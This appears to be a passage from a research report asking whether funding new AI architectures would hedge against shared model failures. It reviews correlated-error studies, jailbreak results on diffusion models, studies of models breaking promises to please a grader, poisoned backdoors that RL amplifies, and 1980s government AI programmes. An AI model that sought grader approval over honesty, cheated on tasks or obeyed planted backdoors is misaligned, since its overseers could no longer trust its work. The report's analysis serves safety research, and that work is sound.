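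The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

These figures are weaker evidence of a common bias than they seem. If two forecasters know nothing and answer 50% to every question, both will be 50 percentage points too low whenever the event happens and 50 points too high whenever it doesn't. Their errors will correlate perfectly, even though they share no flaw except ignorance of the future. Some of the correlation between the three models' errors must also come from this ignorance. Better evidence of a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

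Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a similar objection to the whole field in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors*.) They argue that judging whether models agree too much requires first deciding how much independent models would agree. The usual baselines account for each model's accuracy but treat every question as equally hard.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models are each right on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and within each half their errors are independent:

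| Questions | Each model right | Both right | Both wrong | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| Hard half | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Whole test | 70% | 53% | 13% | 66% |
| Baseline that ignores difficulty | 70% | 49% | 9% | 58% |

The models agree on 66% of questions, against the 58% that the simple baseline predicts, so the similarity formula gives (0.66 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.19. Question difficulty accounts for all of this excess agreement, but an analyst who ignored difficulty would conclude that the models had a common flaw.

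Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. When two models both miss a question with four options, they will choose the same wrong option 33% of the time if each picks at random among the three. If one wrong option draws three-quarters of the mistakes and the other two split the rest evenly, independent models will match 59% of the time, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

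Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Some remained on Hugging Face, where models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was present.

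However, their second experiment shows that allowing for difficulty can also hide a real shared flaw. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the method found almost no excess correlation, because it treated any question that all the models missed as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. A blind spot shared by every model in a test therefore looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right for HELM.

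The choice of baseline doesn't matter to someone relying on two models, because both are still wrong on 13% of questions in the example. In Eckhardt and Lee's reliability model, differences in difficulty are themselves a cause of joint failure. A funder, though, needs to know why the questions are hard. A new paradigm might help with questions that are hard only for transformers trained on internet text, but not with questions that are hard for any system. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give the same questions to capable systems of other kinds, and these leaderboards contain almost none.

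This objection is weaker against Tieman and Markou's result. Their chance correction accounts for tempting wrong answers but not fully for difficulty, so it may overstate how much failure is shared. But the model pairs were tested on largely the same questions, so difficulty alone can't easily explain why the most different pairs had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar ones.

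### Errors that come from shared data

Spiro suggests three reasons why separately developed models might make the same errors: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and the transformer itself. The study can't separate their effects. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were most biased on much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing in their overlapping training data, although a correlation across five topics is weak evidence.

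If the mistakes come from the training data, adding more models may not help much. *Monoculture Robust Learning* is a theoretical study of what several models can achieve when they all learn from one dataset. Some errors depend on random choices made during training. Under suitable conditions, the chance that every model fails on the same case falls exponentially as more models are trained with fresh randomness. Other errors come from gaps in the data, and these affect all the models.

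For example, suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to a rare group. A random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the group is missing, a new architecture trained on the sample might make different guesses about it, but no model could base its guesses on examples from the group. The proof covers simple classifiers and random samples. Internet data is not a random sample, so collecting more of it might not fill the gap.

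### Wrong answers and wrong aims

These studies all count wrong answers, and none measures misalignment. A reward-seeking model could give exactly the same answers as a model with good aims.

Models that give the same wrong answers don't necessarily have the same wrong aims. Gaps in the training data can cause factual errors, while imperfect graders can teach a model to cheat. Two companies' models might make the same factual errors but behave very differently when cheating is possible, as the wide spread of cheating rates on long software tasks suggests.

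To measure directly whether models make different mistakes, testers would put many models through the same situations and record where each one misbehaved. The closest existing data are records of agents cheating on benchmarks, but they contain only a few dozen cases from the models that cheated in similar ways. Serious misbehaviour is probably much rarer, so testers could need millions of situations to estimate how often two models misbehave in the same ones.

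## Does a different architecture go wrong in different ways?

Changing a model's architecture changes some of its mistakes. Image classifiers with different architectures misclassify different images, and state-space models lose details that transformers keep. But small language models with different architectures seem to learn many of the same concepts from the same text. The strongest evidence also suggests that models get the wrong aims from training rather than from architecture.

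### Looking for the same concepts

A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers that encodes the token in context. Researchers can't compare these lists directly across architectures, because the 500th number in one model has no counterpart in another. Instead, they use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that translates each list into "features", which are ideally recognisable concepts such as a digit or the end of an article.

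If x is the model's list of numbers, feature i is active with strength

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Its training rewards it for rebuilding x from the features and penalises the features' total strength, so only a few of the thousands available should be active at once. Two features in different models match if they tend to be active on the same tokens.

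Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with Mamba-130m, a state-space model of similar size. They ran both on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. They also measured how well Pythia's features matched when the architecture stayed the same:

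| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder's features for the same model | 0.81 |
| A second Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the transformer lowered the average by 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowered it by only another 0.02. The two models also used similar internal mechanisms to continue a sequence they had seen earlier in the text. But the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. A concept that matters for misalignment, such as "a grader will check this", would probably be complex, and models this small may not have it.

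*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., September 2026) reported that 99.98% of Mamba-130m's features aligned strongly with a feature in Pythia-70m. The study scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was, and counted any score above 0.35 as strong. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens would need to be active together on only 52 of them to pass. The best match in the study scored 0.41, which would mean being active together on about 58.

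Even this much overlap could be due to chance, because the team did not compare its scores with those of random pairs. Two unrelated features would score 0.35 if each were active on 52% of tokens. Sparse features should be active much less often than that, but the scores are suspiciously uniform, with all but three of the 12,288 between 0.35 and 0.41. The Pythia autoencoder's 32,768 features also gave each Mamba feature more chances of a match, as Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge. The 2024 study is better evidence, since it at least shows how similar two transformers would be.

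In both studies, the transformer and the state-space model were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, although Pythia-70m's version left out duplicates. Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that the structure of language shapes a model's concepts more than its architecture does. But neither study varied the training data, so they can't show how much of the similarity came from the shared text. Shared data is the realistic case for a funder anyway, because a team with a new architecture will probably train it on the usual internet text.

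### Classifiers that misread different pictures

Two models can have the same concepts and use them differently, so comparing their behaviour is a better test than comparing their concepts. The clearest evidence that architecture matters comes from image recognition. *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety* (Filipiuk and Singh, 2022) tested six models at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Two were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters; two were transformers, which relate every patch of the image to every other patch; and two were MLP-Mixers, which mix information between patches in a simpler way. All six had learned from the same image collections.

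Filipiuk and Singh averaged the predictions of two models at a time and tested the pairs on images with added blur, noise and other corruptions. Pairs that combined a convolutional network with a transformer did best on average, better than pairs with a single architecture. On the original images, for example, the smaller convolutional network did better when paired with a transformer than with the larger convolutional network, even though the transformer was less accurate than the larger network.

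The reason seems to be that different images were hard for the two architectures. Transformers did better on heavily blurred images, and convolutional networks did better on images with altered contrast. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this kind of difference makes shared failures less likely. The MLP-Mixers looked the most different, but mainly because they were wrong more often.

Filipiuk and Singh also describe earlier work on images that an attacker has altered to fool a particular model. These images tended to fool other models with the same architecture, but they lowered the accuracy of models with different architectures by only a few percentage points. So changing the architecture can reduce correlated failure even when the training data stays the same, at least for perceptual mistakes and attacks aimed at one model. However, an image classifier doesn't pursue goals, so these results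 are weak evidence about misalignment.

### Jailbreaks of diffusion models

Some language models that generate text in a different way have been tested for safety, mostly against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) found diffusion language models about as safe as ordinary ones under existing attacks, but highly vulnerable to an attack designed for diffusion models.

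*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a defence designed for diffusion models on one such model, LLaDA-8B. With the defence in place, prompts that try to persuade the model succeeded 4.2% of the time, while the diffusion attack succeeded 63.4% of the time. Safety can also differ greatly between diffusion models, even though they generate text in broadly the same way. With a simpler defence, which reminds the model to behave responsibly, the diffusion attack succeeded 86% of the time against LLaDA-1.5 and 34% against Dream-7B.

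Diffusion changes the training objective more than the architecture, and here it seems to have added a weakness without clearly removing the old ones. But we can't tell from similar success rates whether the same prompts work on both kinds of model. Attackers have also had less practice with diffusion models. According to *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026), most jailbreak studies cover models that write from left to right, and researchers have barely explored attacks on diffusion models in which the attacker can only send prompts.

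The best-documented difference in how state-space models behave is in their memory. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), for example, investigates why retrieval breaks in Mamba. That is a failure of ability, whereas a jailbreak is a failure to refuse a user. Studies of these failures don't test whether a model with a different architecture would learn to exploit its grader, which is closer to the kind of failure a misalignment hedge should protect against.

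### Models that side with the grader

Reward-seekers can behave just like well-intentioned models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

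They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Changing what the grader supposedly rewarded therefore made a difference of 16 percentage points for the early version and 78 for the late one.

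In a separate set of coding tests, the documents described different parties as preferring opposite programming styles. As training went on, the model more often followed the grader's preference over those of users or developers, but its choices between other parties changed comparatively little, so the late version wasn't simply more inclined to act on whatever it had read. Directly rewarding cheating had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, whose average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

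The versions of o3 came from one training run on one model, so something in the training, rather than a difference in architecture, must have made the later ones side more with the grader. This shows that a model can become much more of a reward-seeker while its architecture stays fixed, though a different architecture might not have changed in the same way.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one attempt, made during a training course. But Olmo 3 is also a transformer, so the finding suggests that developers may be able to avoid reward-seeking without abandoning the usual architecture.

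### Why training spreads some traits

Researchers have begun to work out mathematically which traits reinforcement learning makes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies the same problem using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

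Let s be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. For a trait that is visible in the answer itself, the equation is:

change in the share of answers with the trait = Cov(ω, s)

A trait such as deference to the user becomes more common if answers that show it tend to gain probability, even if the grader doesn't check for it. Suppose a model follows the user's hint in half of its answers. Those answers are right 80% of the time, and the rest are right 20% of the time. If an update that rewards only correctness makes each right answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong answer 0.8 times as likely, the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 56%.

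Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only when its own answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. A more capable model would probably have less reason to rely on the suggestions. Still, the grader made no mistakes, so a more accurate grader would not have prevented the problem.

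Reinforcement learning can spread a very rare trait in the same way. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the examples used to fine-tune two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could learn to call an outside tool that an attacker controlled. Before reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised that rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on new ones, because the tool gave correct answers and calling it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. The same combination of poisoned data and reward worked on both models, although they came from different companies.

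Pleasing the grader may spread especially well because it is useful almost everywhere. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets reinforced only there, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can get reinforced on all 100. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar argument for why training might favour a single goal that applies in every context. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

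### What a new architecture could fix

The Price equation applies to any system that assigns probabilities to its answers, whatever its architecture, but architecture could affect the equation's inputs. A trait that never appears in a model's answers can't be selected, and a new architecture might make some traits rarer before reinforcement learning or change how an update to one answer affects others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which draws on 318 post-training runs, found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward together help predict how common it becomes.

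However, if *Physics of RL* is right that more varied training can make up for a low starting frequency, a lower frequency might only delay the problem. A new architecture also may not start with very different traits if it learns much the same concepts from the same text, as the Mamba comparisons tentatively suggest.

The table below gives the likely main source of five failures. The last column is a judgement based on this evidence, not a set of test results.

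| Failure | Suspected source | Would a new architecture alone remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing exact details from a long text | Architecture: a memory of fixed size | Yes, if the new design can look back at the text |
| Calling an attacker's tool | Data: poisoned examples, which reinforcement learning then amplifies | No |
| Following a user's wrong hint | Objective and data: following hints often earned a reward | Unlikely |
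| Pursuing the grader's approval | Objective: pleasing the grader earns rewards on many tasks | Unlikely, though it might become rarer or appear later |
| Taking a harmful action that nobody reviewed | Use: an agent can act without supervision | No |

State-space models have a weakness that transformers largely avoid, which is the only clear case of a different architecture going wrong in a different way. For the failures closest to misalignment, a new architecture looks less promising than changing the objective or how the model is used, and Bengio's Scientist AI would change both of these. Developers can also change only what they reward. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits improved results across dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in areas outside the training.

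A direct test of the architectural hedge would take a transformer and a state-space model that had learned from the same text, train both against the same flawed grader, and count how often they cheated on the same tasks. The test would also need a second transformer from a different random start, because even two transformers might not cheat on all the same tasks. Architecture would be a useful source of diversity only if the state-space model and the first transformer cheated on the same tasks less often than the two transformers did. A small version should be affordable, since Soubki and colleagues needed only a model with half a billion weights and 1,600 questions per run to produce a clear change in behaviour.

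## What did the government bets of the 1980s achieve?

Governments have tried to pick an AI paradigm before. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that reason by logic, and by the end of 1983 the United States and Britain had responded with large programmes. None of the programmes produced the intelligent machines its backers hoped for, although each left behind trained people and some useful technology. Work on neural networks, which eventually became the dominant paradigm, continued mostly outside these programmes.

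All three governments relied heavily on symbolic AI, the approach then in favour. A symbolic system uses statements and rules that people have written down, whereas a neural network learns its weights from examples. The best-known kind of symbolic system was the expert system. To build one, engineers interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor or a logistics officer, and turned their knowledge into rules of the form "if these things are true, conclude this".

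### Japan's logic machines

The Japanese called their project the Fifth Generation because it was supposed to follow four generations of computers, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. National pride was part of the motive. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that many people, including many Japanese, thought Japan relied too much on imported science, and that the project was an attempt to break the habit of copying.

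The technical bet was logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules instead of spelling out steps, and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks who Chie's grandparent is, the computer tries to prove that Chie has one, and the proof identifies Aiko. The search for a proof can branch many times, so the project's leaders wanted many processors to follow the branches at once. They aimed for 100 million to a billion inference steps per second, when a typical workstation performed about 100,000.

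*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) lists an investment of ¥54 billion ($417 million) and a staff of around 100 young engineers. But the project's annual spending was less than 1% of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research and development.

The engineers built much of what they had planned, including five parallel machines, a programming language to run on them, a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning. The project's leaders reported in 1992 that they had solved most of the technical problems and completed the prototype (Uchida and Fuchi, in *Preface*). But hardly anyone wanted to buy the machines. A specialised computer takes years to design, and in that time ordinary processors improved so fast that off-the-shelf workstations overtook the project's own.

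The software also had a problem. The designers used languages with committed choice to keep many processors working at once. When several rules might answer a question, the computer picks one and discards the rest, whereas a conventional logic program would go back and try the others. Suppose one rule looks for a grandparent on the mother's side and another on the father's. A computer that commits to the first rule and finds nobody will report failure, even if the second would have found a grandparent. The project had chosen logic because it cleanly linked the statement of a problem to its solution, but the designers gave up part of that link to make the machines run in parallel.

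Judgements of the project are hard to trust because many came from people with a stake in it. A committee appointed by the trade ministry found major contributions to computing, but it had good reason to justify the spending. When Uchida and Fuchi organised an evaluation workshop, they asked for presentations from foreign researchers who had collaborated with the project. On a favourable but fair reading, the project trained a generation of Japanese researchers, gave its software away and advanced the study of parallel programming. Its interest in parallel hardware was also sound but early. Chip makers turned to putting several processors on each chip after single processors stopped getting much faster in the 2000s, by which time the project had been over for a decade.

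### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

Japan's announcement alarmed the US Congress, and DARPA used the alarm to win money for a programme that its computing staff already wanted. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the programme's cost at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before it was finished, so Roland and Shiman had unusual access to the agency without having to please it.

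DARPA's original plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), illustrates the need for better machines with a story about a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. An enemy defeated it by sending four planes in a tight group that suddenly split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group and lost all four. The fix was simple, but soldiers in the field couldn't make it, and programmers at home needed several days. DARPA expected expert systems to solve this kind of problem because people could read their rules, ask for an explanation of a decision and change the rules quickly.

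The agency proposed to improve chips, parallel computers and AI software together, and to test the results in three military applications:

| Application | What DARPA wanted in 1983 | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Trips of up to 50 km across country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h | An average of 14 km/h on a road in 1987, before DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate | An assistant that would take over routine tasks and warn of faults and threats | Some useful components, but no complete system |
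| Battle management | A system that would predict enemy actions and compare responses for naval commanders | Two expert systems that helped the navy with planning and analysis |

The vehicle needed several technologies to advance at once. DARPA estimated that its expert system would have to apply 7,000 rules a second, when existing ones managed 50 to 100, and that its vision system would need computers hundreds or thousands of times faster than the best conventional ones. But DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had to give public demonstrations on a fixed timetable, so its engineers looked for existing techniques that would work in the next demonstration and avoided risky new ideas from the universities.

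The vehicle's one real success came in the summer of 1987, when a visiting team from Hughes Aircraft got it to drive across open country, around gullies and bushes, on a route it had planned itself. No autonomous vehicle had done this before. The army, which had no requirement for a robot vehicle, was unimpressed, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white.

The battle management project went better, largely because its developers worked closely with the people who would use it. They set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed the software the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried the software under realistic conditions and told the developers what to fix.

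The main technical bet failed more generally. DARPA paid two companies to develop an all-purpose expert system that could be filled with knowledge about any subject, and neither produced one that the applications could use. Roland and Shiman report that even Edward Feigenbaum, whom they call the father of expert systems, conceded that the first generation was narrow, brittle and isolated. DARPA had chosen expert systems to get away from machines that couldn't handle unexpected situations, but they turned out to have much the same weakness.

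Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that AI lacked ideas rather than money, and compared pursuing it to trying to row to the moon. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, while Schwartz favoured parallel computers, which were improving quickly. By the early 1990s DARPA had dropped machine intelligence as the goal in favour of high-performance computing. It never gave Congress a full account of what had happened to the original plan.

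Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* compares DARPA's huge spending on AI unfavorably with Tim Berners-Lee's development of the World Wide Web, which had almost no financial support. The comparison is a little unfair, since the web ran on the internet, which grew out of earlier research that DARPA had funded. The web's success is better evidence for funding shared infrastructure than for leaving research to chance.

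The case for the programme is stronger than its missed targets suggest. Its work on speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded its 1983 goals. By 1988 DARPA estimated that the programme had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science and 120 earn master's degrees. The programme also paid for MOSIS, a service that manufactured chips designed by university researchers, letting them test ideas they could not otherwise have afforded to build. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART, a program for planning military transport, saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on AI. They give no calculation, so the claim is best treated as a sign of how highly DART's users rated it. They conclude that the money was probably better spent than in most government research programmes.

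### Britain's consortium

Japan invited Britain to join its Fifth Generation project, and a British delegation went to Tokyo in 1981 to discuss it. Instead of joining, the government set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. A minister told the House of Lords that the government did so at the request of an industry worried about foreign competition (Hansard, 1983). The committee led to the Alvey Programme, which had £350 million to spend over five years.

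The programme was an odd choice for Margaret Thatcher's government. *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987) asks why ministers who advocated competition and opposed picking winners paid rival firms to work together on a few selected technologies. Part of the answer is that the research was "pre-competitive", meaning that companies and universities shared the work before anyone had a product to sell. The trade and defence ministries and the Science and Engineering Research Council provided the public money (Hansard, 1988). Civil servants and people from industry ran the programme together, and by April 1984 they had received more than 200 applications (Hansard, 1984).

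Knowledge-based systems, a broader name for expert systems and their relatives, were one of Alvey's four research areas. The others were chips, software engineering and how people interact with computers. Alvey therefore depended less on the success of symbolic AI than the Japanese project did, because better chips and software would be useful whichever paradigm won. It also brought public money back to AI research, which the government had stopped supporting at most British universities ten years earlier, after a very pessimistic review by the mathematician James Lighthill.

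Brian Oakley, who directed the Alvey programme from 1983 to 1987, later accepted that it had less impact than it could have had. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he argues that paying for research is not enough to create a high-technology industry, but credits the programme with closer links between companies and universities and with a pool of highly skilled people. The National Audit Office published its value-for-money report, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988), three months before the programme was due to end, which was too early to know whether the research would lead to successful products.

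By then, a committee of officials and academics had proposed a $1.5 billion successor that addressed Oakley's point by devoting nearly half the money to putting the technology to use (Stansell, in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*). The government instead began to reduce its funding in 1988, according to the reference entry *Alvey Programme*.

### Three bets on one paradigm

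In 1983 symbolic AI was the main bet, and three governments added to it at about the same time rather than hedging against it. Their programmes had separate staff, budgets and contractors, so they provided something like developer diversity, but very little paradigm diversity.

The programmes also shared some difficulties. Japan built specialised computers for logic programming, which ordinary computers then overtook. DARPA, on a smaller scale, bought its researchers specialised machines for LISP, the favourite programming language of symbolic AI, just as the field was moving to general-purpose workstations. By Littlewood and Miller's reasoning, at least one of the three programmes should have backed a different method.

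Each government had a reason to back the same approach as its rivals. Backing the same losing approach as a rival does relatively little harm, because the rival loses too. Ignoring an approach that makes the rival rich or powerful is much worse. Fear of falling behind can therefore lead competitors to make the same bet, even though the world as a whole would be safer if they made different ones. But this doesn't always happen. Japan chose an unusual kind of computer because it wanted to stop following the Americans, and Germany's SPRIND has a similar motive today.

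Japan's Fifth Generation project does look like a hedge if we compare it with the rest of the computer industry instead of the rest of AI. Most of the industry was betting that single processors would keep getting faster. The project would have been very valuable if that bet had failed in 1990, and it cost little compared with the industry's own research budget. But the bet didn't fail until the 2000s. An alternative has to still exist when people need it, so funders may have to pay for it for decades without knowing whether anyone ever will.

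The American programme also shows why it is hard to run a hedge as part of a single plan. DARPA supported many lines of research because nobody could tell which would succeed. Roland and Shiman point out that this improved the odds that at least one would work, but also produced software that didn't fit together. That was a serious problem because the programme's vehicle needed vision, planning and hardware to be ready at the same time. A funder who wants systems that fail independently should avoid plans in which each system depends on the success of the others.

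### Who paid for neural networks?

Research on neural networks had fallen out of favour in the United States after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple networks. Roland and Shiman cite the writer Daniel Crevier's view that the book almost halted American work in the field. The way DARPA distributed money may have made this worse. Critics complained that it concentrated its computing grants in a few places, which made the opinions of the leading researchers there matter more.

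Geoffrey Hinton was among those who carried on. He spent five years at Carnegie Mellon University (CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*), which became one of the main contractors for Strategic Computing, and moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. He says he moved partly because of a fellowship from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets part of its money from government. The fellowship let him continue this research while teaching.

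In 2004, when most researchers still doubted that neural networks would ever be practical, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded the institute to start a programme on them (CIFAR, 2024). Hinton directed it until 2013, the year Google bought his neural-network company. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, another member of the programme. Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

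The Canadian institute's support for a small group with an unfashionable idea is the best historical argument for funding a paradigm that is out of favour. DARPA wanted a vehicle by 1987, whereas the institute gave the group years to work on its idea.

But the story is easy to exaggerate, and much of it comes from the institute itself, which has an interest in telling it favourably. Hinton had already worked on these problems in Britain and the United States and might have continued without the fellowship. The programme the institute had started in 1983 covered AI and robotics in general, so the institute wasn't betting against symbolic AI in the 1980s.

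Other governments came round to neural networks fairly soon. Schwartz began funding them at DARPA in the late 1980s, and Japan's trade ministry supported them in the 1990s. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, who had been building their own self-driving vehicles alongside Martin Marietta's, produced an early result. With money from a later DARPA programme, they built a vehicle that used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted. It reached 100 km/h on a highway, well above the top speed in the 1983 plan, although a highway is much easier to drive on than open country.

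The Canadian grants are also a selected example, remembered because neural networks succeeded. To know whether funding unfashionable ideas is a good policy, we would also have to count all the ideas that received patient support and failed. Even a low success rate might be acceptable, because a few researchers cost far less than a programme on the scale of Strategic Computing, and one success can be enormously valuable. But a funder can't estimate that rate from one famous success.

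Canada's support hedged against a different danger, that symbolic AI would stop making progress. Nobody chose neural networks because their failures would be safer. Neural networks worked so well that almost every leading developer now uses them, and they have become the shared method that today's funders want to hedge against. The sale to Google also came 26 years after Hinton's fellowship. A funder who fears that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years can't wait that long for an alternative to mature.

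## What has DARPA learned from funding explainable and assured AI?

DARPA has learned more about checking narrow AI systems than about building fundamentally different ones. Since 2017 it has started four programmes to address much the same problem: neural networks perform well, but the people who rely on them can't tell why a network made a decision or when it will fail. Two of the programmes, Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy, mostly kept the networks and added explanations and monitors. The other two, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) and CLARA, aim to build logic into the systems.

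The programmes attempt to combine the readable rules of DARPA's 1980s expert systems with neural networks' ability to handle real-world conditions.

### Explanations for users

The Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), who helped to run and evaluate it, review it in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The programme was intended for people like intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to act on a system's recommendation, rather than for engineers. Eleven teams developed explanation techniques, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

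DARPA's explainable AI programme found some evidence that accuracy and explainability can go together, although DARPA had initially assumed that the most accurate systems are the hardest to explain. Guided zoom, a Berkeley technique designed for explanation, checks whether a classifier is relying on the same kind of visual evidence as it did in training, and corrects the answer if not. It produced modest gains, raising one network's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who took over the programme in 2019.

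About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, most of them unsupervised. They preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could hinder performance. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people with no training in biology sorted breast cancer cells into four categories. After a little practice they did almost as well as the network, so the explanations didn't help them.

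Users' preference for explanations is weak evidence that the explanations work. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations helped people no more than showing them how confident the AI was. A convincing but wrong explanation could be worse for a military operator than no explanation at all.

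One of the better tests involved radiologists and a system for detecting collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explained each of the system's decisions by showing similar examples from its training data. The radiologists could then predict the system's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had learned something about the system, as the tool intended, but this doesn't show that they made better diagnoses.

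### The agent that knew its lines

The programme's most useful result may have come from a failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to explain an agent that had learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent played about as well as a person. It would approach an enemy and turn onto a side path at the last moment, apparently on purpose.

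The team wanted explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have carried on if the enemy had not been there", but their software couldn't produce any that made sense. After much debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was the agent. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player to new positions. The agent's score fell sharply each time, even when the change should have made the game easier. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule about enemies to explain. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so.

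The training algorithm made some difference. In a game called CoinRun, an agent trained on 10,000 variants by the method used for Amidar coped with 80% of new variants, while one trained by another common method coped with 90%. But with every algorithm the team tested, agents trained in one environment did badly in even a slightly different one.

Explanations did help people in the team's final study, which used the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants could choose when to hand control to an AI helper that was good in some situations and bad in others. After seeing explanations, they understood better when to use it and scored higher. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. An earlier version had failed because the game was too complicated for anyone to learn how the AI behaved in the hour available.

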